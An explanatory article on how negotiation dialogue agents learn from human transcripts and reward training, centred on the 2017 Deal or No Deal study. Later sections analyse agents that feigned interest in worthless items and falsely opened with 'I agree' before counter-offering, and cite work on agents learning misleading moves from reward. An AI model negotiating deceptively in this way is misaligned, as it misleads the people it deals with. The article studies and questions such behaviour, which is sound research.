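# Training negotiating agents on human negotiation dialogues: what they learn and what they copy

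## How an agent learns to negotiate from transcripts

A negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains in ordinary language with a person or another program. Since 2017, many researchers have built such agents by training a neural network to predict what people wrote and did in written negotiations. Some then train the network further to get better deals. Either stage can give the agent a habit. It may concede early because the people in the transcripts did, or hold out because doing so raised its score during the later training. It can be hard to tell from the agent's behavior which stage a habit came from.

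### Dividing items and haggling over a price

*Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts negotiation dialogue datasets into integrative ones, where both sides can gain, and distributive ones, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The largest integrative dataset it lists contains 5,808 dialogues in which people divide a set of items. The largest distributive one contains 6,682 dialogues in which people haggle over the price of a single item.

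*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) sets the rules of the item-dividing task. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has a private list of item values that add up to 10 points for the whole pool. Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. To Ana, the book is worth 4, each hat 3 and the balls nothing. To Ben, the book is worth 1, the hats nothing and each ball 3. If Ana takes the book, one hat and one ball, she scores 7 and Ben scores 6. The split is nearly even, but both would score more if Ana swapped her ball for Ben's hat, which would give her 10 and him 9. This second deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change can improve it for one player without making it worse for the other. If Ben also gets the book, Ana scores 6 and he scores 10. That deal is Pareto-optimal too, so the players do compete over the book.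 A negotiation that ends without a deal is called a walk-away, and both players score 0.

Haggling has no such hidden swaps. A seller of a used bicycle will take no less than $160 and a buyer will pay no more than $220; these limits are their reservation prices. The gap of $60 is the surplus, and the deal divides it. At $180 the seller gains $20 and the buyer $40. Every price between the limits is Pareto-optimal, since a dollar more for one is a dollar less for the other, and so the share of the surplus is what separates a good haggler from a poor one. Had the buyer's limit been $150, there would be no surplus and walking away would be the sensible result. (The best-known haggling corpus, made from Craigslist advertisements, gives the buyer a target to aim for instead of a hard limit.)

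An average score over closed deals overstates how well a stubborn agent performs, because it leaves out the negotiations that ended without a deal. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), agents trained on a selfish reward averaged 6.79 points when negotiating with people, compared with 6.28 for agents trained on a fair reward, when the researchers excluded walk-aways. When they counted walk-aways as 0 points, the scores no longer differed significantly. The agreement rate is also misleading, because it doesn't measure how good the deals are. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language-model agents on price negotiation and found that the frontier models reached agreement at close to the maximum rate but still differed in how much surplus they captured.

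### What likelihood training aims at

Likelihood training, or imitation, adjusts a model so that it gives the highest possible probability to what people said and did in the transcripts. The model reads the agent's goals, g, and the conversation so far, and spreads probability over all the words that could come next. The training program then looks up the probability of the word the person actually wrote, xₜ, and adds up a loss over the whole dialogue:

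L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, g)

A word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Over many passes through the transcripts, the program adjusts the network's parameters to lower the total loss. The same formula applies when the unit is a whole move, such as accepting an offer, instead of a word. The resulting agent is called the supervised model.

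Suppose 100 recorded sellers faced the same offer in the same circumstances, and 70 accepted while 30 made a counter-offer. If the model accepts with probability q, its average loss is −(0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)). The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5. It rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9, because the model then gives a counter-offer a probability of only 0.1, and it is infinite at q = 1. The loss is lowest when 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 0.61. The ideal imitator therefore accepts 70% of the time. Its loss stays above zero because people in the same position did different things.

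This calculation does not include money. In the bicycle example, the seller's limit is $160 and the buyer has offered $180, so accepting gains $20. If a counter-offer brings $200 three times in four and the buyer otherwise walks away, countering gains $30 on average, and a seller who cared only about profit would always counter. If the buyer instead walks away three times in four, countering gains $10 on average, and the same seller should always accept. The model accepts 70% of the time in both cases, as long as the recorded sellers did.

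### What the supervised model copies

The agent therefore learns to copy moves according to how often people make them, not how well they work. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a theoretical study of imitation, allows the "expert" whom the learner copies to follow any policy, without assuming that it is a good one. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim of supervised learning as mimicking average human behaviour.

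The average can be taken quite literally. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider several people who each respond to the same situations, and show that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the mean of theirs. A model that draws its replies faithfully from that mean cannot score higher than the best of the people. But designers often draw replies at a low "temperature", a setting that exaggerates whatever the model already favours, and then the limit no longer holds. Chess models that had seen only games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached about 1500 at a temperature near zero. Low temperature works like a majority vote, and a vote cancels blunders that differ from player to player. (A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them.)

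Lewis and colleagues sampled words at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. Applied to the 100 sellers, that turns 70% acceptance into 84%. The agent therefore improves on people if most of them are right to accept, but if most accept too soon for the same reason, it makes their mistake more often than they do.

The model also copies behavior that made sense in the recorded people's setting, whether or not it makes sense in the agent's. Lewis et al. paid their crowd workers $0.15 a dialogue, plus $0.05 for a maximal score. A worker who argued for another five minutes could gain at most five cents, and could have spent that time on the next dialogue. Workers therefore had a clear incentive to settle, though we can only guess how much it shaped the transcripts. An agent trained on them would carry any such effect into bargaining over a real bicycle. He et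 al. encouraged their workers to embellish the goods, so a model that predicts those workers well will embellish too.

When the transcripts contain nothing like the current situation, the training loss does not constrain the agent's reply. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how mistakes can then compound. An imitator that errs with probability ε in situations the expert visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can lead it into situations the expert never visited, where it makes more. With a 1% error rate and ten turns, the worst case is an average of one mistake per conversation, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound. Their remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it with those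 answers added to the data. This is not possible with a fixed corpus of negotiations alone, because there is no expert to ask.

Foster and colleagues have since softened this result by proving that, with the logarithmic loss given above, the imitator's shortfall need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total payoff stays within a fixed range and the class of possible models is not too complex. This is encouraging for long dialogues, but the proof assumes that the imitator acts in the same environment as the expert, and in a negotiation the environment is largely the other party. The proof therefore doesn't cover a buyer who repeats one demand six times, or one who bargains differently when they suspect they are dealing with a machine.

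### Encoders, dialogue acts and pretrained models

The example of 100 sellers in identical circumstances is a simplification. Real conversations rarely repeat word for word, so a model has to pool evidence from similar ones. The part of the network that does this, the context encoder, turns the agent's goals, the item description or the dialogue so far into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The agent's next move depends on this vector, so two situations with nearly the same vector get nearly the same reply.

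Early agents used recurrent networks, such as the GRU and the LSTM, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary of the past in a hidden state. In the network that Lewis and colleagues built, one GRU reads six integers, the count and value of each of three item types, and encodes them as a vector. A larger GRU processes the conversation and receives that vector as input with every word. Without the vector, the model could learn what people ask for on average, but not how their requests depend on how much they value each item.

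Designers can also shrink the set of possible replies. A dialogue act is a short code for the move a speaker makes, so "How about 150?" becomes propose(price=150). He and colleagues used fewer than ten kinds of move, so even a few thousand dialogues supply many examples of each. The code leaves out the tactic, which is how the speaker presents the move, for instance by sounding certain or appealing to sympathy, so another component has to supply it.

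Newer agents start from a pretrained language model, a large network that has already undergone likelihood training on a lot of general text, much of it from the web. That text includes haggling, advice about haggling and novels in which characters haggle, but it rarely records what each side privately wanted. A corpus of negotiations links each utterance to a role and a goal. Researchers fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on such a corpus with the same loss, which shifts it from imitating a broad range of writers towards imitating the narrower group of people in the corpus.

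Most models that the public uses have also gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant and makes it less human-like again. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the choices of about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their own base models in almost every comparison. The gap was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it was larger in newer generations. Fine-tuning on human choices had the opposite effect, and one model trained on part of the data improved by 0.28 standard deviations on new tasks.

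In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small instruction-tuned model to predict the next turn in 11,118 everyday dialogues. Likelihood training raised the mean log-probability of the human replies from −3.56 to −1.72. Rewarding the model instead for high scores from an automatic judge, which compared its replies with the human ones, raised those scores but lowered the log-probability to −4.4, or to −10.2 if the model reasoned before replying. These dialogues were not negotiations, but *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on human play in the board game Diplomacy moved language models' mix of negotiation tactics closer to the human mix.

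### Why designers begin with people, and what they do next

Human transcripts teach an agent to write readable language, which it can lose if it is trained only for a score. They also give it a usable first policy. A network that starts by producing random words will almost never reach a deal, and it can't learn from conversations that all end in 0 points. A model trained on transcripts to predict what people say can also serve as the agent's negotiating partner during reward training, which takes thousands of conversations. Most projects can't hire humans for all of them.

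The second stage is usually reward training, which makes moves more likely when they lead to a better score, most often through reinforcement learning. The agent holds a complete conversation with a simulated partner, a fixed model that plays the human, and the program scores the outcome. If the agent has averaged 5 points so far, the program raises the probability of the words it used after a deal worth 8 and lowers it after a deal worth 2. Unlike the likelihood loss, this training takes payoffs into account, so a seller that gains $30 by countering and $20 by accepting will drift from 30% counter-offers towards 100%, whatever the recorded sellers did.

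In early work, the agent's partner was typically the supervised model. Lewis and colleagues kept that model frozen because, when they updated both sides at once, the language drifted away from human language. The agent therefore learns what works against an imitation of people, which does not always work against people. Developers still train simulated partners on human utterances. For example, *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user that learns to predict the human side of conversations with assistants and then serves as a practice environment for other agents.

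Some recent work trains negotiators without human negotiation transcripts. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) keeps the two stages, but the first uses filtered transcripts of language models bargaining with each other. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, skip the first stage. They took pretrained models of four sizes, gave them no negotiation dialogues to imitate, and trained them as sellers by reward alone against frozen commercial models as buyers. On a scale where 1 is the seller's best possible contract and walking away carries a penalty of 0.3, their 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.525 before reward training and 0.601 after the better of two training runs. General pretraining and post-training had already given the models readable language and a usable starting policy.

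## The 2017 DealOrNoDeal model and its readiness to concede

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues built a supervised model that learned to bargain from raw transcripts, without anyone first labelling the moves in them. It wrote fluent English but got poor deals, and they called it "overly willing to compromise". There is some evidence that it conceded more than the people in the transcripts, so the fact that those people had little money at stake may not fully explain its concessions.

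### The corpus

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The dialogues cover 2,236 scenarios, each of which fixes the pool of items and their value to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players can never both score 10.

Players exchange messages until one of them marks the deal as done. Each then enters the final split separately, and if the two entries conflict, both score 0. A player can give up only after ten turns.

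Most conversations ended well before that, averaging 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, or about 50 words in all. He et al. counted 2,719 different words in the whole corpus, compared with 13,928 in their own corpus of haggling dialogues. The negotiators reached a deal in 80.1% of the dialogues, and 76.9% of the deals were Pareto-optimal. The average score was 6.0, which apparently counts failed negotiations as 0. If so, agreed deals averaged about 7.5.

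Workers received the five-cent bonus only for a maximal score, so a worker who could no longer reach 10 points earned the same for 9 points as for 2. Accepting the current offer was usually the fastest way to finish, because workers could end the game without a deal only after ten turns. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) reused the game to train newer models in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They concluded that the original pay scheme encouraged workers to end each game as quickly as possible, because playing more games paid better than playing well. (They give the base pay as $0.10, not $0.15.) They paid their own workers $0.20 for every point.

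### One dialogue, two training examples

Each dialogue yields two training examples, one from each speaker's side. In a short dialogue that Lewis and colleagues reproduce, the pool holds three books, two hats and one ball. Agent 1 asks for the books and hats and offers the ball. Agent 2 wants a book as well, agent 1 agrees, and agent 2 marks the deal as done. The two examples look like this:

| | Agent 1's example | Agent 2's example |
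|---|---|---|
| Goals: count and value of books, hats and balls | 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| Messages marked as written | The opening demand; "Ok, deal" | The request for a book; the signal that the deal is done |
| Messages marked as read | The request for a book; the signal that the deal is done | The opening demand; "Ok, deal" |
| Final split to predict | Self: 2 books, 2 hats. Partner: 1 book, 1 ball | Self: 1 book, 1 ball. Partner: 2 books, 2 hats |

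Both examples contain the same words in the same order. They differ in the goals, the labels that show who wrote each message, and the side from which the final split is described.

Agent 1 scores 8 points here and agent 2 scores 4. Both examples count equally in training, so the model learns as much from the person who scored lower as from the person who scored higher.

The researchers held out 252 scenarios with 526 dialogues for testing, so the model had to bargain over combinations of items and values that were not in its training data. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator*, which documents a public copy of the corpus, lists 1,052 test examples, two for each dialogue.

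### The network and its loss

The GRU that encodes the agent's goals turns the six integers into a vector of 64 numbers, hᵍ. In the example above, it produces different vectors for agent 1 and agent 2, although they are negotiating over the same books, hats and ball.

The larger GRU, which reads the conversation, has a hidden state of 128 numbers. At each step it combines its previous state with the previous word and the goal vector:

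hₜ = GRU(hₜ₋₁, [xₜ₋₁, hᵍ])

The network compares the new state hₜ with a vector for each word in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities for the next word. It receives the goal vector at every step, so it doesn't have to keep the item values in memory throughout the conversation.

During training this GRU predicts the words of both speakers. From agent 1's side, it learns to predict the opening demand and also the partner's request for a book, although it sees only agent 1's values. When it negotiates, it generates words only on its own turns and reads the partner's words on the others. (Its ability to predict the partner matters later, because it lets the model simulate how a conversation might continue.)

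After the dialogue ends, the model has to output what the two sides agreed. A closing message such as "Ok, deal" doesn't name any items, so the model needs information from earlier messages. A bidirectional GRU, which reads the dialogue both forwards and backwards, produces a vector for every word. An attention mechanism then takes a weighted average of these vectors. It can put most of the weight on words that name items and very little on a greeting. From this average and the goal vector, separate classifiers predict how many of each item go to each side.

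The program considers only splits that assign every item to exactly one player. With three books, two hats and one ball, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 such splits, so the program can check each one and pick the most probable.

The training loss has a part for the words and a part for the final split:

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₀ … xₜ₋₁, g) − α Σⱼ log p(oⱼ | x₀ … x_T, g)

The sum over t is the ordinary likelihood loss for words, and lowering it trains the model to write like the workers. The sum over j covers the six numbers of the final split, o, and lowering it trains the model to predict who gets what from a finished conversation. Lewis and colleagues set α to 0.5, so an error in the split counts half as much as an equally improbable word. They left out final choices on which the two workers disagreed.

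Neither sum contains the score. The item values appear only in g, as a clue to what a person with those values would say.

The model did well at what it was trained to do. Its perplexity on the test dialogues was 5.47, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among five or six words at each step. This was the best score of any version whose perplexity the researchers reported.

### How it bargained

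The researchers then had the model negotiate with Mechanical Turk workers. They told the workers they were talking to other people, and few appeared to realize they weren't. The researchers also ran the model against a copy of itself. The table compares both sets of results with the human dialogues in the corpus.

| Who negotiated | Average score, all dialogues | Average score, agreed deals | Agreement | Pareto-optimal share of deals |
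|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (corpus) | 6.0 | about 7.5 (calculated) | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| Model and person | 4.7 and 5.8 | 6.2 and 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Model and its copy | 5.4 and 5.5 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |

The model scored 1.1 points lower than its human partners over all dialogues and 1.4 points lower in the deals it closed. Its conversations with people were also shorter, averaging 5.3 turns compared with 6.6 in the corpus.

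Concession alone doesn't explain these numbers very well, because it should have raised the partners' scores above what people usually get. The model's partners averaged 5.8 points, compared with 6.0 for people playing each other. Most of the points the model failed to win seem to have gone to neither side. Consistent with this, the share of Pareto-optimal deals fell by about ten percentage points when the model replaced one person and by more than 25 when it replaced both.

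Early acceptance can cause this kind of waste. Suppose a partner asks for all the hats and balls but values only the hats. If the negotiator answers "deal", the balls go to someone who doesn't value them, when the negotiator could usually have got them by asking, without the partner losing anything. The model may also have asked for the wrong items, and the averages don't separate these two faults.

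The agreement rates are also puzzling. Compared with pairs of people, the model reached a deal more often with a copy of itself, as one would expect of an agreeable negotiator, but slightly less often with people. Lewis and colleagues do not break down the failures, so some may be cases in which both sides thought they had a deal but entered different splits.

In self-play, 76% of the model's messages appeared word for word in the training data. This is less surprising given that the messages were short and the vocabulary small. The model can also use a copied message to make a different decision. A worker may have written "ok deal" when offered 8 points, and the model may send the same words when offered 2.

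### Why it gives in

Lewis's slides from a talk about the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, illustrate the problem with an exchange in which the partner says they will take everything and the model agrees. The paper suggests that accepting is often a more likely reply for the model than making a counter-offer because there are fewer ways to agree than to propose something else.

Suppose 40% of people in a certain position accept, using four phrasings equally often, so each phrasing has a probability of 10%. The other 60% make a counter-offer, using 60 different messages with a probability of 1% each. The four most likely messages are then all acceptances, even though most people make a counter-offer.

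The size of this effect depends on how the model picks its reply. If it samples from the unmodified probabilities, it accepts 40% of the time, as people do, however many phrasings there are. If it always sends the most likely message, it always accepts. Lewis and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Squaring the probabilities of whole messages gives acceptance a weight of 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 and counter-offers a weight of 60 × 0.01² = 0.006, so the model would accept 87% of the time.

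The real model, however, applied the temperature to one word at a time, which weakens the argument. Counter-offers differ in their details but often start alike. Suppose 20% of people accept with "ok" and 20% with "deal", while 40% begin a counter-offer with "I", 10% with "no" and 10% with "how". Squaring these shares gives acceptance a total weight of 0.08 and counter-offers 0.18, so the model accepts only 31% of the time, compared with 40% for people. The temperature could therefore make the model accept more or less often than people do, depending on how the workers' opening words were distributed, which the paper does not report.

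The model may instead have learned to concede from crowd workers who didn't much care about the outcome. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* that badly designed pay leads workers to choose short, "easy" negotiations, and that supervised agents pick up the habit and become passive.

But a model that bargained just like the people it copied should score the same as them on average, because the values are random and neither side has a built-in advantage. The model lost by 1.1 points, so it must have been softer or less skilled than the people who wrote the transcripts, unless the workers who tested it bargained harder than those people did.

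Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, ran a comparison that largely removes this doubt. They paired workers at random with either a model or another person. People who played against people averaged 6.64 points and 6.36 turns. A word-by-word recurrent network similar to the original model averaged 5.30 points against people, and its conversations lasted only 3.96 turns. Any general haste among the workers would have affected both groups, so it can't explain the difference. (The short conversations don't prove that the model accepted too soon, since it may also have made offers so generous that people took them at once.)

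When the same supervised network simulated the outcomes of ten possible replies and sent the most promising one, its average score in agreed deals with people rose from 6.2 to 7.1. The network had therefore learned to produce better replies from the same workers' dialogues, but chose them too rarely when it selected replies by likelihood.

Separating what a message does from how it is worded has given mixed results. Yarats and Lewis built a supervised model that first picks one of 50 learned codes for the effect of its message and then writes the message. In 1,000 dialogues with a comparable network that had no such codes, it sent stock replies such as "deal" or "ok" 245 times, while the other network sent them 815 times. It averaged 6.75 points against the word-by-word network, well above the 5.33 that the word-by-word network scored against a copy of itself. Against people, however, its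 conversations were shorter still, at 3.07 turns, and it averaged 5.42 points, hardly better than the word-by-word network's 5.30. This suggests that the stock replies were not the main problem.

Dialogue acts are another way to separate the decision from the wording. He et al. found that models trained on acts negotiated harder than models trained on words, even with supervised learning alone. Kwon et al. also used acts, with only five types, but still describe supervised agents as passive. Even with acts, acceptance and counter-offers are not quite on equal terms, because there is one way to agree and, in the example above, 24 possible splits to propose.

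A simpler fault could produce much of the same behavior. The model may have learned how often people accept offers without learning which ones they accept. If, for example, half of all offers are good, and people accept 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, a model that matches their overall rate but cannot tell the offers apart will accept 60% of each. It will then accept twice as many bad offers as people do. To do better, it would have to work out the proposed split from a sentence, multiply the items by their values and compare the total with what it could realistically get. A small network trained on a few thousand dialogues may not have done this reliably, and the low share of Pareto-optimal deals suggests that it didn't.

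A much larger network did not clearly do better when trained on the same human dialogues. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, on 300 of them, excluding any that ended in 0 points. It averaged 4.8 points against people, close to the 2017 model's 4.7. The same model fine-tuned on dialogues produced by the stronger GPT-4 averaged only 4.2, so the human dialogues were at least no worse as training data. The comparison with 2017 is loose because people in the newer experiment earned money for every point, which gave them more reason to bargain hard.

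None of these results shows how soft the workers were in absolute terms. When two soft bargainers meet, each gains the points the other concedes, so their average score could be 6.0 whether both bargained hard or neither did. Some workers certainly bargained hard. In one human dialogue that Lewis shows, one player makes a final offer, the other demands an even split, and each tells the other to leave with nothing before one of them settles for a hat and a book. This example doesn't show how common such arguments are in the corpus.

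The existing data could settle part of this. The public records that Hugging Face describes include both players' values, so a researcher could calculate what each offer was worth and compare how often people and the model accepted offers of the same value. If the model accepted more often at every value, it was too soft. If it accepted more of the bad offers and fewer of the good ones, it couldn't tell them apart. To find out whether the low pay made the workers concede, a researcher would have to collect new dialogues between people paid by the point and train the same model on them. Liao and colleagues paid by the point, but their workers negotiated with language models, so the experiment produced no new dialogues between people to train on.

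## Feigned interest in the DealOrNoDeal agents: copied or discovered

Lewis and colleagues tried to get better deals from the supervised model with reward training, which changes the network itself, and dialogue rollouts, which change only how it chooses a message. Agents using these methods sometimes asked for an item worth nothing to them and later gave it up as if that were a concession. Lewis and colleagues took this feigned interest as a sign that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". Whether they are right depends partly on how often people did the same thing in the transcripts, which nobody seems to have counted.

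### Reward training against a frozen partner

During reward training, one copy of the supervised model learned by negotiating with a frozen copy. After each conversation, an algorithm called REINFORCE adjusted the probability of each word the learner had written, in proportion to

R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) (r − μ)

Here r is the learner's score, μ is the average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue in words and γ is 0.95. If the average is 5 and the learner scores 8, the last word gets a reward of 3, while a word 30 places earlier gets 3 × 0.95³⁰, or about 0.64. An opening demand therefore gets much less credit or blame than the message that closes the deal.

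The learner went through 4,086 simulated conversations. After every four reward updates, the researchers made one supervised update on the human dialogues, which pulled the wording back towards English. The learner's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, so it could still predict what people write almost as well as before.

Freezing the partner prevented the drift in language that occurred when both copies learned. The score doesn't reward English, so if both copies keep changing, they can come to give words new meanings. A frozen partner has learned to respond only to the English of the transcripts.

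Joint learning is less of a problem when designers fix the vocabulary. Xiao and Georgila, in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Methodologies in Two-Party and Three-Party Negotiation Dialogue* (2018), trained agents to furnish a room together by choosing from a short list of dialogue acts, which left no wording to drift. Agents that had learned alongside each other found the best solution in 82.0% of dialogues, compared with 85.6% for agents that had practised with a fixed, hand-written partner. (Their agents shared a common score, so they had less reason to mislead each other.)

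The drift became a famous press story in the summer of 2017, when newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down its bots because they had invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), an early rebuttal, collects some of the coverage, including an Australian channel's talk of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives a sounder account. When the bots had no incentive to stick to English, they produced strings such as "i i can i i i everything else", which Kahn translates as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. The researchers changed the training because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and the project continued. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a company spokesperson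 also says that the new language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". Kahn calls the shorthand efficient, but Lewis and colleagues report only that the language diverged and publish no test of how well it worked.

### Choosing a message by simulating the rest of the conversation

With rollouts, the agent drafts ten candidate messages before each turn. For each one, the network simulates five ways the conversation might continue, writing both sides' words until the dialogue ends. The program averages the agent's scores from the five simulations, and the agent sends the candidate with the highest average.

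The program also multiplies each score by the probability the network gives to the final split. This lowers the value of vague agreements, because both players score 0 if they enter different splits.

Suppose two hats are worth 5 points each to the agent and everything else in the pool is worth nothing to it. One candidate message asks for only the hats. The agent gets both hats in three simulations and one hat in two, for an average of 8 points. Another candidate asks for the hats and all the books. The agent gets both hats in four simulations and one hat in the fifth, for an average of 9, so the program sends this message. The agent asks for books that are worth nothing to it because the simulated human gave up both hats in one more simulation. These numbers are invented and leave out the adjustment for unclear splits.

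The network receives the agent's item values but not the simulated human's, so hints in the conversation are its only information about what an offer is worth to the simulated human.

### Scores against people

Both additions produced large gains when the agent negotiated with the supervised model, but smaller gains or none when it negotiated with people. In each pair of scores below, the agent's score comes first.

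| Agent | Against the supervised model, all dialogues | Against people, all dialogues | Against people, agreed deals | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 6.2 and 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 6.4 and 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.4 | 7.1 and 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 8.0 and 7.1 | 57.2% |

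The agent with both additions did best on agreed deals, where it beat people by 8.0 to 7.1. But only 57.2% of its conversations ended in agreement, because people often preferred no deal to giving in. Its average across all conversations was 4.6, no better than the imitation agent's 4.7.

It did score more than its human partners overall, but mainly because they scored so poorly. They averaged 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for people who faced the supervised model. The two sides together earned 8.8 points per conversation, compared with 10.5 when the supervised model negotiated.

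Reward training alone lowered the agent's overall score against people from 4.7 to 4.3, counting failed negotiations as 0. Lewis and colleagues write in their introduction that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform supervised ones in negotiations with humans. For reward training alone, this holds only for agreed deals, where the reward-trained agent scored 6.4 and the supervised agent 6.2. Rollouts alone raised the overall score to 5.2 and lowered the human partners' score by only 0.4 points.

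### Four books that were worth nothing

Lewis and colleagues publish one conversation between a human and an agent with both additions as an example of feigned interest. The pool held four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the books and ball were worth nothing. To the human, each book was worth 1 point, and the hats and ball were worth 2 each.

The agent opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else, which would have given it 10 points and the human 2. The human refused, writing that the ball was "not going to give me anything". The agent then asked for the hats and offered the rest. The human accepted, and the agent scored 10 points to the human's 6.

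The agent had given up four books that were worth nothing to it, and the human had gained 4 points, so the second offer was better for the pair than the first. But if each side had taken one hat, the human would have scored 8 points instead of 6, and the agent 5 instead of 10. If the opening demand helped the agent, it presumably did so by making a 10–6 split look like a compromise.

We can't tell from one conversation whether feigning interest helped, because the human might have accepted the same offer at the start. In another published dialogue, an agent of the same type reached the same 10–6 result without feigning interest. Only the book and the hat were worth points to it, so it offered the three balls in its first message. When the human asked for the book, the agent repeated its original demand, and the human eventually agreed. Lewis and colleagues don't report whether people accepted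 offers more readily after feigned interest than without it.

The agent also never made a false statement. Asking for the books is not a claim about what they are worth, and the agent did need the hats. Taken literally, the only false statement in the conversation came from the human, because the ball was worth 2 points to them. (They may have meant that 2 points was too little.)

### What the transcripts supplied

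Lewis and colleagues argue that the deception came from the pursuit of reward. They write that people in the transcripts were "generally honest", so the supervised model would give a deceptive message a low probability. An agent that chooses by expected score might send it anyway. The paper gives no count of honest and dishonest messages to support the claim about honesty.

The probability can't have been very low, however, because rollouts only choose among messages that the network generates. A message with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear among the ten candidates in about 1% of turns, and one with a probability of 1 in 20 would appear in about 40%. REINFORCE has a similar limit, since it can only strengthen words that the learner generates. If the agents feigned interest often, the network they started from must have produced such demands fairly often too.

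The supervised model could have feigned interest even if no worker ever did. In the human dialogue with three books, two hats and a ball, one worker asked for all the books and hats and then gave up one book. Each book was worth a point to that worker, so both the interest and the concession were real. If the books had been worth nothing, the same messages would have been feigned interest. A model that learns the usual sequence of demand and concession, but only loosely connects it to the item values, will sometimes feign interest by accident. The supervised model may well have had this fault, given how many of its deals wasted points.

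Reward training is unlikely to correct such an accident, because asking for a worthless item lowers the agent's score only if it makes the partner refuse, and the simulated partner gave in easily. Rollouts can even favour a useless demand by chance. Suppose all ten candidates give the agent a 60% chance of both hats and a 40% chance of one, for a true average of 8 points. With only five simulations each, at least one candidate will average 9 points or more about 98% of the time. The agent sends the candidate with the highest average, and some of the messages chosen this way will include a pointless request for books.

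If the agent did choose feigned interest for its payoff, rollouts are a more likely cause than REINFORCE. Rollouts score an opening demand directly by simulating where it leads, whereas REINFORCE gives openings little weight. Rollouts also changed the agent's choices more. Lewis and colleagues measured how highly each version of the agent ranked the messages people had sent, out of 2,083 possibilities. The average rank was 522 for the supervised model, 518 after reward training and 844 with rollouts, while a random order would average about 1,042. This measure covers all kinds of messages, so it's only indirect evidence about feigned interest.

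Another habit of the agent with both additions shows the mixture of copying and reward more clearly. It often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that, in the transcripts, messages beginning with "I agree" often come near the end, and partners rarely respond with more bargaining. The network would then predict that an offer is more likely to succeed if it begins this way. On this explanation, the agent learned both the phrase and the expected reaction from people, and pursuing reward led it to use the phrase when it didn't agree.

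Counting cases of feigned interest could separate these possibilities. Using the item values in the public corpus, a researcher could find every case in which someone asked for an item worth 0 to them and later conceded it. The same count for the supervised model and each later version would show where the behavior increased. If people did it as often as the final agent, copying would be enough to explain it. If people rarely did it but the supervised model often did, it would look like an imitation error that reward training did not remove. The claim that the agents learned to deceive by pursuing their goals would hold only if the behavior became more common still after the researchers added reward training or rollouts.

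A later paper, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), uses the same game to study how language-model agents mislead each other about the value of items.

### Earlier agents that learned to mislead from reward alone

An agent can learn misleading moves without any human transcripts. Efstathiou and Lemon (2014), in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours*, built a game in which two players trade wheat, rock and sheep. The learning agent needed four wheat and five rocks to win, while its opponent needed four wheat and five sheep. In one version, the agent could also announce "I really need wheat", or rock, or sheep. It received a reward for a win or draw and a penalty for a loss, only at the end of each game. After 1.5 million training games, this agent won 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.5% for an agent that couldn't make announcements.

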